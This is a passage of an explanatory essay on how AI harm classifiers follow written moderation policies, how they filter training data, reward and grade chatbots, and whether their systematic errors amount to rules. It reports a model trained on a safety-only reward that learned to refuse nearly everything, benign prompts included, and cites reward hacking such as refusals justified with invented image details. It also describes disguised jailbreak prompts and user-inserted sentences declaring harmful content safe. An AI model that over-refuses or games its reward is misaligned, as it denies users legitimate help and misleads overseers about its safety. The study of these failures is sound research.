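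To measure steerability, Alloula and colleagues gave each judge the same N requests under the standard policy s and an altered policy s′, and counted the changed verdicts:

steerability = (number of requests for which f(x, s′) ≠ f(x, s)) / N,

where f(x, s) is the judge's verdict on request x under policy s. In the multilingual dataset, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average. For 779 requests, that means about 39 changes where there should have been at least 117.

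### Why "1" and "2" worked better than "safe" and "unsafe"

To check whether the judges had failed to understand the new policies, Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety from the instructions. They asked the judges to sort the requests into categories 1 and 2 instead, defined by the same rules. Steerability more than doubled but still fell short of what the policies required.

Alloula and colleagues explain this by dividing a judge's task into two steps, recognising what a request is about and then applying the policy to it. They suggest that safety training gives the judge strong expectations about the second step, which a few lines of policy can't overcome. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training leaves a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a text promoting self-harm deserves the label "unsafe", and a policy that calls such texts safe shifts the odds by a factor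 of 20. The odds are then 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1, so the judge still outputs "unsafe". Training creates no such expectations about the labels "1" and "2", so the odds start at 1 to 1 and the same policy moves them to 20 to 1 in favour of the label it prescribes.

The table gives the judges' average balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each of the two possible correct answers, so guessing would score 50%.

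| Policy | Judges answer "safe" or "unsafe" | Judges answer "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Relabelling restored the accuracy that the judges had lost under the policy on self-harm and sex, but it barely helped under the stricter policy. When the judges also saw the chatbots' answers, relabelling lowered their accuracy under that policy from 68.4% to 49.4%. The steerability measure counts all changed verdicts, including changes for the worse, so a more steerable judge isn't always more accurate.

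Some of the gain may also have come from plainer instructions. The prompt with "1" and "2" stated which category applied to each subject, whereas the safety prompt asked the judge to work out whether a request was "high severity" and therefore unsafe. The two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy under the standard policy, which is evidence against this explanation. But the judges' training would have helped them with either prompt under that policy.

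A control experiment used an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The researchers had language models write 240 short texts about ball sports, other sports and subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges sorted more than 95% of them correctly, even though they still had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". These judges could apply a definition they had never seen before, so their difficulty with the altered safety policies can't have come from a general inability to follow instructions.

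The researchers then gave the judges the sports policy along with the multilingual requests, many of which were plainly harmful. None mentioned sport, so all of them were safe under that policy. Most judges labeled them safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from the AI company Cohere, mislabeled between 15% and 45%. The majority's success complicates the explanation from expectations, because these judges called harmful texts "safe" when the policy was about something else. Perhaps the judges treat a policy about ball sports as a new task, while an edited safety policy looks enough like the familiar one that they label texts as they usually would.

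Steerability differed considerably between models, and more accurate models weren't consistently more steerable. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, so newer models aren't automatically better at this. Some resistance to steering may also be deliberate. If a chatbot's user can insert a sentence declaring bomb-making instructions safe into the prompt, the operator will want the classifier to disregard it. But a classifier trained to resist such sentences may also resist the operator's instructions.

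The two experiments asked for different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the high scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Shieldstral's test. Shieldstral's questions were mostly about what a text contains, and a model can answer "no, this isn't physical violence" about a kidnapping without calling the kidnapping safe. In that respect they resemble the sorting task with "1" and "2". Calvi and colleagues also let gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reason at length before it answered, while Alloula and colleagues told the judges not to explain their answers and limited their output. Neither CoPE nor Shieldstral was among the 13 judges, so we don't know whether their training on contradictory policies or contrasting questions makes them more steerable.

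### A clause for reclaimed slurs

A platform that wants to protect reclaimed slurs would presumably add a clause saying so to its policy. Chance and Chang (2026) tried this in *Policy Over Purpose*, using the 300 posts from the IYKYK study of three slurs. They tested nine systems, all from 2024 or earlier. Four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The ninth was Perspective, an older system included for comparison.

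Members of the relevant community judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the post's author belonged to that community. Chance and Chang took the majority answer as correct and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the systems agreed with it, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the scores ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. The systems agreed with the community most often about the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04.

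About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. GPT-4o beat that only when the prompt included definitions of both uses. The paper reports the same for OpenAI's moderation service, which it says gave written labels and explanations. The documented service returns only scores and flags, so it is unclear what produced those results. WildGuard treated every reclaimed use as a harmful request. Its developers designed it to screen what people ask chatbots, and Chance and Chang acknowledge that social media posts are outside its intended use.

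The definitions helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse. Their effect on the models' explanations was more uniform. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", became common in explanations of "reclaimed" verdicts, and words from the other definition, such as "low opinion", became common in explanations of "derogatory" ones. The word "reclamatory", also from the prompt, was most prominent in explanations of why a slur was *not* reclaimed. A model can therefore cite the policy fluently in support of a wrong verdict, much as the realists suspected judges of doing.

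The effect of a new clause is easiest to see with ShieldGemma, because it returns a score instead of an explanation. Its standard hate speech policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation and rescored all the posts. The score fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Suppose a reclaimed use scores 0.60 and an abusive one 0.55, with a threshold of 0.50. Under the standard policy, the classifier blocks both. With the new clause, average reductions would bring the scores down to 0.47 and 0.49. The clause would then work much like a higher threshold, allowing the post the platform wanted to protect but also an attack that its policy still prohibits.

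The effect also varied with the slur. For the n-word, the clause lowered the scores of reclaimed and derogatory posts almost equally, by 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, it lowered them by 0.02 and 0.05. Yet ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. Reclaimed posts made up most of the sample, and the model had been flagging too many of them, so almost any general reduction in its scores would have raised its F1. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model followed the clause.

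Not all of this is the models' fault. The annotators had often disagreed with one another, so the majority answer is a shaky standard. The researchers had also told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but most of the systems weren't given that instruction. The prompt with definitions included it, but the simpler prompt didn't, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard never received it. Even a classifier that follows the policy perfectly can't apply an exemption for reclaimed slurs without information about the post's author.

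### The same pictures under five policies

Pictures avoid some of these difficulties, since a weapon or a kiss is usually visible. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test called SafeEditBench from about 60 pairs of pictures. Each pair is a harmful picture and a copy in which an image-editing model changed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A classifier can't tell the two apart by their general appearance.

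People labelled all the pictures under five policies, which another AI model had written. No picture in the set breaks Policy 1, the most permissive. Policy 5 prohibits even a kiss, and 59% of the pictures break it. The table shows five models' F1 scores, except for Policy 1, where it shows the share of pictures each model correctly called safe.

| Model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
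|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (general) | 65% | 15% | 24% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| QwenGuard-7B (safety) | 16% | 14% | 33% | 66% | 52% |
| LlavaGuard-7B (safety) | 49% | 17% | 32% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama Guard (safety) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

Policy 1 prohibited none of the pictures, but Qwen2.5-VL flagged more than half of them and QwenGuard flagged 84%. Llama Guard had a perfect score under Policy 1, but it also found no violations under Policies 2, 3 and 5, so that score doesn't show that it followed the policy. Piao and colleagues say that models do well under Policies 3 and 4, which reflect common social norms, but the figures support this only for Policy 4. F1 tends to be low when few pictures break a policy, because a few wrong flags can outnumber the correct ones, so it is safer to compare models under one policy than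 to compare policies.

QwenGuard, a safety model, did worse than the general model Qwen2.5-VL under every policy. In one example, the policy explicitly allowed photographs of guns in museums, but QwenGuard flagged a revolver in a museum display because it was a firearm. Training on a single policy seems to make a model less likely to follow the policy it is given. After fine-tuning on labels from Policy 1, Qwen2.5-VL called every picture safe under all five policies.

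They also trained a version on edited pairs of pictures, rewarding it for correct verdicts under the policy in its prompt. This version did better than the original under Policies 1, 2 and 4 but slightly worse under the other two, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem.

All the models in this test were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and most were from 2024 or 2025. Qwen2.5-VL did better than its predecessor Qwen2-VL under four of the five policies, which suggests some progress between generations. This test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and neither did those of Alloula and colleagues or Chance and Chang. Those models may well follow unusual policies better, but high accuracy on ordinary safety benchmarks wouldn't show that they do.

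### Vague policies and disregarded ones

When a policy-in-prompt classifier gives a surprising verdict, the policy's wording may be at fault. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive content about protected groups" without defining what is offensive or which groups are protected, so a model has to rely on what people generally find offensive. In Hart's terms, such a policy has a large penumbra. A model that fills the gap with what it learned in training isn't violating the policy, which left the choice open. But a judge departed from the policy's core when it treated harmful requests about self-harm as unsafe even though the policy had just declared them safe.

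A clearer definition helps if the policy is vague, but not if the classifier disregards it. An operator can find out which problem it has by asking several people to apply the policy to the same posts without conferring. If they disagree, the policy needs clearer wording. If they agree with one another but not with the classifier, the policy is clear enough, and the classifier either lacks information the people had or isn't following the policy.

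Chakrabarti and colleagues automated part of this check. They had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then used a labelling tool built on GPT-4 to label the same texts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people looked for the ambiguity and rewrote the policy, until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 of more than 90%. This is a sensible way to find vague wording, but the results of Alloula and colleagues highlight a weakness, which is that a labeller whose labels depend little on the policy will also give the same labels under both wordings. At this stage, the researchers reviewed only the texts on which the labels differed, so they could have missed an error that the tool made under both wordings.

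An operator can test whether a classifier follows its policy by changing the policy's meaning as well as its wording. The newspaper could run the islanders joke through its classifier with a sentence that protects regional groups, with a sentence that expressly excludes them, and with no policy at all. If the classifier removes the joke only when the policy protects regional groups, the policy text determines the verdict. If the verdict is the same all three times, improving the policy's definition will not change it.

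## What happens when a harm classifier trains and grades AI models?

A classifier error that blocks a single comment on a newspaper's site can spread much further when a company uses the same classifier to build a chatbot. The company can use it to choose the chatbot's training texts, reward its answers during training, and grade the finished product.

Suppose people on the islands greet close friends with "Morning, you thieving gull". To an islander it means roughly "hello, old friend", but the classifier gives it a harm score of 0.86, because its training data contained many insults with the word "thieving" and nothing written by islanders. The company uses this classifier at every stage, with a threshold of 0.80.

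### Filtering the training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Many developers score these texts for toxicity and drop those that score above a threshold. In the example, the filter drops forum threads and stories in which islanders greet each other, along with anything else on those pages.

Researchers often used Perspective to train and grade AI models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Another 83 tested it against other detectors, 50 used it to study online discussions, and 18 critiqued it.

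Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind were the first to measure the effects on a model closely, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained the same model on versions of C4, a collection of web text, that left out documents Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. They then had each model continue each opening in RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. After a toxic opening, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 87% to 41% with the strictest filter. Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic.

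Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, roughly on par with an unfiltered model a third of its size. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering hurt predictions about actresses more. It also hurt predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with four other ways of detoxifying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All four relied on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which for a text of n words is

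perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-associated English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when they continued a tweet in African American English. Xu and colleagues traced this to the same skewed labels and examples that bias toxicity classifiers.

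Those models are tiny by current standards, and later studies have mostly examined filters and finished models separately. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they described in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is often scarce and misrepresented in open training collections.

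In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guard models on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. But a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the bias depends on the filter. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That figure is rough, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

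The gap in prediction also persists in recent models. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine recent open models the same problems in standard and African American English. The dialect was harder to predict for all nine, and the average difference in log probability corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Yang trained no models, so we can't tell from the study how much of this comes from toxicity filters. The dialect's scarcity in training data could produce a gap on its own, and Welbl and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.07% of documents in C4.

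Filtering toxic text out of the training data may not be the best way to get a polite model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding text from the abusive forum 4chan made a model more toxic at first but easier to detoxify. After detoxification, it was less toxic than a model trained without that text.

### Rewarding safe answers

After this first stage, developers often train a model by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a program assigns the answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When a user of the islands' chatbot writes "Morning, you thieving gull, is the ferry running?", the classifier gives an answer that returns the greeting a harm score above 0.80, so that answer gets no reward. An answer that ignores the greeting gets the full reward, and so does a short lecture on respectful language.

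The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with the safety classifier Qwen3Guard supplying the whole reward. The reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard classed both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3Guard's developers thought the model might learn to refuse everything, so they also tried a mixed reward, which was a second model's helpfulness score, capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. The table gives the results when the model answered without reasoning first.

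| Training | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Most of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful, so many refusals were appropriate. But 210 were benign, and if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of those.

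The developers graded the result with two other judges instead of Qwen3Guard, to avoid what they called "metric hack". The two judges' safety scores were nearly the same for the model that refused everything, since almost any judge classifies a refusal as safe, but differed by more than 11 percentage points for the model that gave real answers. Even with an outside judge, the measured safety depended on that judge's boundary between safe and unsafe.

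Other developers have used the same classifier more broadly. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard supplies one reward for safety and another for answering sensitive but acceptable requests. The second reward discourages blanket refusal, but any error in how Qwen3Guard classifies safety still directly affects the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further ways a model can earn a safety reward it doesn't deserve, including correctly refusing a request but justifying the refusal with invented details about a picture.

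Whether rewards penalise dialect is less clear. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score answers for general quality and not only for harm. The models matched human preferences less well on African American English, by 4% on average, and often scored mainstream English higher. A year later, Yang tested ten reward models and found only small preferences, for standard English in algorithm problems and for the dialect in planning problems. So a reward model might well not penalise the islanders' greeting, though the company's toxicity classifier would.

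### Grading with the same classifier

The company finally gives its chatbot thousands of test prompts and counts the answers that score above 0.80. "Thieving gull" rarely appeared in the chatbot's training, and the chatbot learned not to repeat it, so the phrase adds nothing to the count. A rival chatbot trained on the island forums returns the greeting correctly and gets a worse toxicity grade. The company's records look consistent because the filter, the reward and the test all contain the same mistake. An islander could point it out in a minute, but the process doesn't include consulting one.

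Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the research on toxicity used circular evaluation. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then judged the resulting models by Perspective or by benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's errors scored well because the test counted those errors as correct answers. In effect, the field defined toxicity by one product's threshold. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that they haven't measured how strong the effect is.

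Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective because it matched the automatic test most closely, but they also asked people to rate the output. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false positives, because little real toxicity was left. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Pushing the score lower would mainly have removed more harmless text.

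Human raters also disagreed with Perspective about dialect. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation for tweets in African American English, against 14% for tweets in white-associated English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both, though they read only 100 samples of each.

Switching to a second classifier helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. In one experiment, Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's output with a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade, but they trained it on the Civil Comments dataset, whose toxicity labels came from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective. Stranisci and colleagues found that two guard models from different organisations agreed fairly often with the list of sexual words, even though a word list doesn't account for context.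 If the islands' company had bought its test from another supplier, that supplier's classifier might also have flagged "thieving gull".

### Minimising a moderation score

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias make a low score from OpenAI's moderation service the stated goal for a model's answers. Their method leaves the prompt's words alone and adjusts its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words and word fragments. If X stands for the prompt's embeddings and f(X) for the answer, the quantity to minimise is

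Φ(X) = the highest category score of f(X).

The service doesn't reveal how its scores depend on the text, so the method finds a direction by trial. It adds small random changes U₁ to U₈ to the embeddings, generates an answer for each, and computes

g = (1/8) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ,

where μ sets the size of the changes. A change that raised the score pulls g towards itself, so the method takes a step in the opposite direction. It repeats this up to ten times and stops once the score is below 0.1.

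On 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past safeguards, OpenAI's service flagged 218 answers from Llama 3.1 before the procedure and none afterwards. For Gemma 3, the smallest of the five models, the number fell from 278 to 59. The same service was used to set the goal and decide when to stop, so these counts show that the procedure lowers OpenAI's score, but they are weaker evidence that people would find the answers less harmful.

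A score that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy, and searching for a low harm score can find the proxy's mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, and a model gives a harmful answer every time. A single answer has a 10% chance of passing. If the system retries until one passes, up to ten attempts, and the misses are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each pass would count as a success, even though the answer was harmful. A directed search could find these misses more often than blind retrying, because it moves towards whatever lowers the score.

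There is no direct evidence that Saglam and Kalogerias's search mostly found harmful answers that the classifier missed, and there is some indirect evidence against it. The method worked least well on Gemma 3, which they suggest may have had too little safety training. It isn't obvious why better safety training would help the search find harmful answers that the classifier misses. More probably, the search often led models to give cautious answers they had already learned to give. A few hundred human ratings of the answers before and after the search would settle much of this.

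Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective in the same double role in their earlier paper, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026). They stop at a score of 0.5 to prevent "over-optimization", and cite a finding that Perspective agrees with human raters 88% of the time at that threshold. Stopping early is sensible, but agreement on ordinary text may not carry over to text selected for its low score. Welbl and colleagues also found that high scores became less reliable after detoxification.

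### The case for a shared measure

Researchers had good reasons to grade with a classifier anyway. The full RealToxicityPrompts test requires 25 continuations of each of 100,000 openings, or 2.5 million texts per model. Three raters per text would have to make 7.5 million judgements, and Welbl and colleagues had people rate only 300 samples for each setting. The Perspective classifier was free and scored a text in about a tenth of a second.

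Human raters are also inconsistent, and the work can distress them. In the DeepMind study by Welbl and colleagues, agreement between raters was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha. A classifier at least applies the same boundary to every model, so researchers can compare results from different laboratories. Average human ratings largely tracked Perspective's scores across the detoxification methods in the DeepMind study, so the scores were a reasonable guide to big differences.

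This defence works only if the measure stays the same and the classifier's errors affect all the models about equally. Perspective's measure changed, so Saglam and Kalogerias had to rescore every competing method. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of every chatbot's answers, the ranking stays the same. But the two island chatbots differ in exactly the phrase that the classifier gets wrong, so the defence fails for them.

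A cheaper compromise is to have a classifier score everything and people check a sample weighted towards high scores, as Welbl and colleagues did. The rival chatbot's greetings would turn up in that sample, and the checkers would see that they were harmless. The sample wouldn't show what the company's own chatbot had lost, because that chatbot no longer produces the phrase. To find that out, somebody who knows the dialect would have to read the pages the filter removed.

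## Is a systematic error a mistake or an unwritten rule?

The islands' classifier always treats the greeting "thieving gull" as harmful, although no policy prohibits it. The company should fix this if it is a mistake. If it is an unwritten rule, the company should defend or repeal it, and someone should tell the islanders about it in the meantime. Which it is depends on what counts as the rule, and there are four serious answers to that question.

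### The boundary is the rule

Holmes's bad man would look only at the classifier's boundary, because it determines whether a post appears and most posts get no later review that could change the result. Douek (2021) reports in *Governing Online Speech* that Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. The company can't hold a hearing on each one. Its users learn the rule as Llewellyn's lawyers learned the law, by noticing what officials do, and some change their spelling to avoid the classifier.

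On this view, the classifier's boundary is the rule, so the company prohibits "thieving gull" and its published policy is an incomplete summary of its prohibitions. The view is useful for warning people about what will actually happen to them, but as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, no ruling can be wrong. It would also mean that OpenAI's engineers were repealing a ban on mentioning black women when they corrected their classifier's reaction to the phrase, and nobody involved would describe the correction that way.

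### The text is the rule

Finding a false positive requires comparing the verdict with something else, and the written policy is the obvious candidate. Companies make this comparison too. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who admitted in January 2025 that "we have been over-enforcing our rules". His admission would make no sense if a rule were whatever the company enforces.

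Users can also hold the company to the written policy. A commenter whose sentence about a Jewish baker was removed can show that the policy doesn't prohibit it.

The weak point of this view is that publishing a text doesn't make anyone apply it, as King Rex's subjects found. Suppose the newspaper has known for five years that its classifier removes every comment with the word "Jewish" and has done nothing. Each removal is still an error under the written policy, but a newcomer who trusted that policy would be badly misled about what the comment section allows.

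### The rule is the whole system

Both views start from the single verdict. Douek argues that this habit comes from American free speech law, with its famous individual plaintiffs, and doesn't suit a service that decides millions of cases. Errors are certain at that scale, so the useful questions are how many to accept and which kind to prefer.

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important moderation decisions come before any post is reviewed, when the company designs the system. It criticizes what it presents as the usual picture of moderation, in which something like a court applies something like a statute to one post after another. On the podcast *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek gave the example of Facebook's "break-glass" measures. Before some elections, and before the trial over George Floyd's killing, the company enforced its rules more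 strictly and slowed the spread of posts, knowing it would catch more acceptable speech by mistake. Such measures can change the enforced rule for a few weeks without any change to the policy or the model.

Individual appeals provide little evidence about such choices. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Facebook set up to review its decisions, once reported 20 appeals from people whose own posts had been removed for every appeal against someone else's post. As Douek told Hendrix, there is no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. People appeal more often over their own posts because they care more about them. Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, compares moderation to mass adjudication by a bureaucracy and argues that no other kind of institution can settle disputes on this scale.

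Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that the usual picture was a straw man. Scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades, and she had written in 2018 that software did the vast majority of it. That part of the dispute is mostly about credit. Her logical objection matters more here. If moderation is a system, individual decisions are parts of it, and nobody can understand the system while ignoring them. On the large platforms she studied, users' reports and reviewers' decisions fed back into the automatic filters and changed them.

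Douek grants that individual errors can be warning signs of a failing system, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. But Klonick's objection goes further than she takes it. Measuring an error rate means counting individual errors, and somebody has to judge each one against a standard. A company can't choose which kind of error to prefer until it has a written policy, or something like one, that separates errors from correct decisions. The system view best describes how a verdict comes about, but its definition of error has to come from the text.

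### There is no rule, only a pattern

A rule is something that people can state, follow and cite against each other. A trained classifier is a long list of numbers. Its regular results don't show that it is following a rule, since clouds also produce rain fairly regularly and nobody thinks they are following one.

The reasons for a classifier's verdicts start to disappear before training begins. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally record a label but not the guideline that led them to it, so the link between the instructions and the examples is lost. The paper found only one earlier annotation method, for antisemitic posts, that required annotators to name the guideline they had used.

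Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, add an argument from randomness. In machine learning, engineers write a training procedure, and running it twice can produce two different models. Machine learning therefore doesn't fit the comparison of a law to a mathematical function, which takes in facts and returns a verdict. Ordinary software fits it well, because an if-then instruction always gives the same output for the same input, and scholars of internet law have long had a slogan that "code is law".

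Their example is credit scoring. Suppose engineers run the same training code many times on different samples of data, and every resulting model scores the same two applicants. Each applicant ends up with a range of scores, and the ranges overlap. Some models clearly separate the two people, while others can't tell them apart. Nobody has a true credit score to check against, so nobody can say which models are right. Cooper and colleagues conclude that such a procedure allows no firm line between correct and incorrect. (A classifier that tells cats from dogs is different, because the animal in the picture really is one or the other.)

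Part of the variation comes from random choices that engineers can describe with probabilities. The rest has no probabilistic guarantees, because it comes from hardware and from software that decides how to run a calculation while it is under way. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qian and colleagues trained models with the same code, data and random seed. Measures of the models' fairness still differed by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met an American legal threshold for fairness and another violated it.

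Cooper and colleagues concede that judges vary too, but argue that the law treats inconsistency as a fault and has ways of reducing it, while machine learning needs randomness to work. Officials also have to explain their decisions and face questions about them.

The randomness alone doesn't prove much, because users face one finished classifier, and plenty of real rules have arbitrary origins, such as which side of the road to drive on. The lack of reasons is a harder objection to answer, because hardly any user could state what a classifier prohibits, while every driver can state the rule about the road.

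### "Rules by the millions"

Keydar and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have a name for something between a rule and a pattern. They start from the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because it leaves a police officer or judge to weigh the circumstances.

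Facebook's policy on hate speech began as a standard and became more like a rule. In 2011, Facebook asked users for mutual respect in about 50 words. The policy grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. Over that period, the company published its moderators' internal guidelines, defined terms such as "slur", and listed forbidden comparisons, including those of people to cockroaches and locusts. It also wrote exceptions, including one for people who curse at a gender after a break-up.

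Enforcement moved in the opposite direction. Early filters searched for words on a list, so a moderator could always name the entry responsible for a removal. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were more flexible, but people still chose the labels. A large language model has learned how people use words from vast amounts of text, and it can respond to sarcasm or coded references that no policy lists. Keydar and colleagues compare this to the way an official applies a standard. Users therefore read a policy that resembles a speed limit, but the software enforces something closer to a ban on unreasonable driving.

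They don't think "standard" is quite the right word either, because a model doesn't weigh values and interests as a judge would. They propose that it applies "rules by the millions", tiny patterns learned in training that each push the verdict one way or the other. Because these patterns act together and have different weights, the result can be as flexible as a standard even though every step is mechanical, and nobody can find out which patterns decided a case.

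As an illustration, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and an old antisemitic claim that nearly every major television channel and advertising medium in the US is Jewish-owned. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it appeared alone and when it began with "According to Steve Bannon", the right-wing strategist, but not when it began with "According to NYT". The researchers conclude that the model reliably changes its classification when the relevant context changes and ignores noise.

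Three sentences can't establish that. None of them contained irrelevant noise, which changed some verdicts in *Jagged Judges*. The newspaper's name also may not have been a good reason to change the verdict, since attributing a false claim about Jews to the New York Times might make it more damaging. Gemini had only a one-sentence definition, so the experiment shows how a model applies a vague policy. A model given all 1,300 words of Meta's policy might behave differently. Meta didn't announce that it was testing large language models for enforcement until May 2025, after nearly all of the growth in its policy.

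Calling a model's millions of patterns "rules" also stretches the word. People can cite a rule when they criticise a decision, but nobody can cite one of these patterns, and nobody ever agreed to them. The description helps explain why the boundary is so hard to state, but saying that users must obey these patterns comes close to saying that there is no rule at all.

Systematic errors are much better candidates for unwritten rules than the rest of what a model has learned, because they are regular enough to state in one sentence. People can test and object to a pattern such as "a comment that mentions gay people is more likely to be toxic."

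### How far the comparison with courts holds

A court's decision becomes final after the parties have argued and run out of appeals. A classifier's decision takes effect immediately, without argument, and stands unless somebody complains or a reviewer steps in. It is formally less final than a court's judgment because the operator can reverse it at any time, but it is still final for a user who never appeals.

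Appeal judges publish their reasons, and lawyers quote them in later cases. A conventional classifier gives no reasons. A language model can write some on request, but its explanation of one verdict normally has no effect on the next. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content, so a company that uses a conventional classifier has to supply the reasons itself.

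Training labels look a little like precedents, since past decisions shape new ones. A lawyer can argue that an old case was different, or that the court decided it wrongly, because the published report contains the facts and the reasoning. A labelled dataset records the decisions but not the reasons for them. A user also can't argue that her comment differs from the examples that produced her score, because the score doesn't show which examples those were.

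In these respects a classifier resembles a jury, which usually gives a verdict without reasons and sets no precedent. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point*, a book chapter on Facebook's Oversight Board, argues that people who decide cases for platforms should look more like juries than judges, because they need to know local conditions more than they need expertise in rules. But a toxicity classifier trained by anonymous crowdworkers has none of a jury's local knowledge.

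Predictability depends on having a text to reason from. A conventional classifier treats identical posts more consistently than any group of judges, but that doesn't make its decisions on new posts predictable. Cooper and colleagues note that the law stays largely predictable because lawyers can resolve most of its ambiguities by reasoned analysis. A user can't reason from a policy to a classifier's score in that way, and even long experience with the old model may mislead her after an update.

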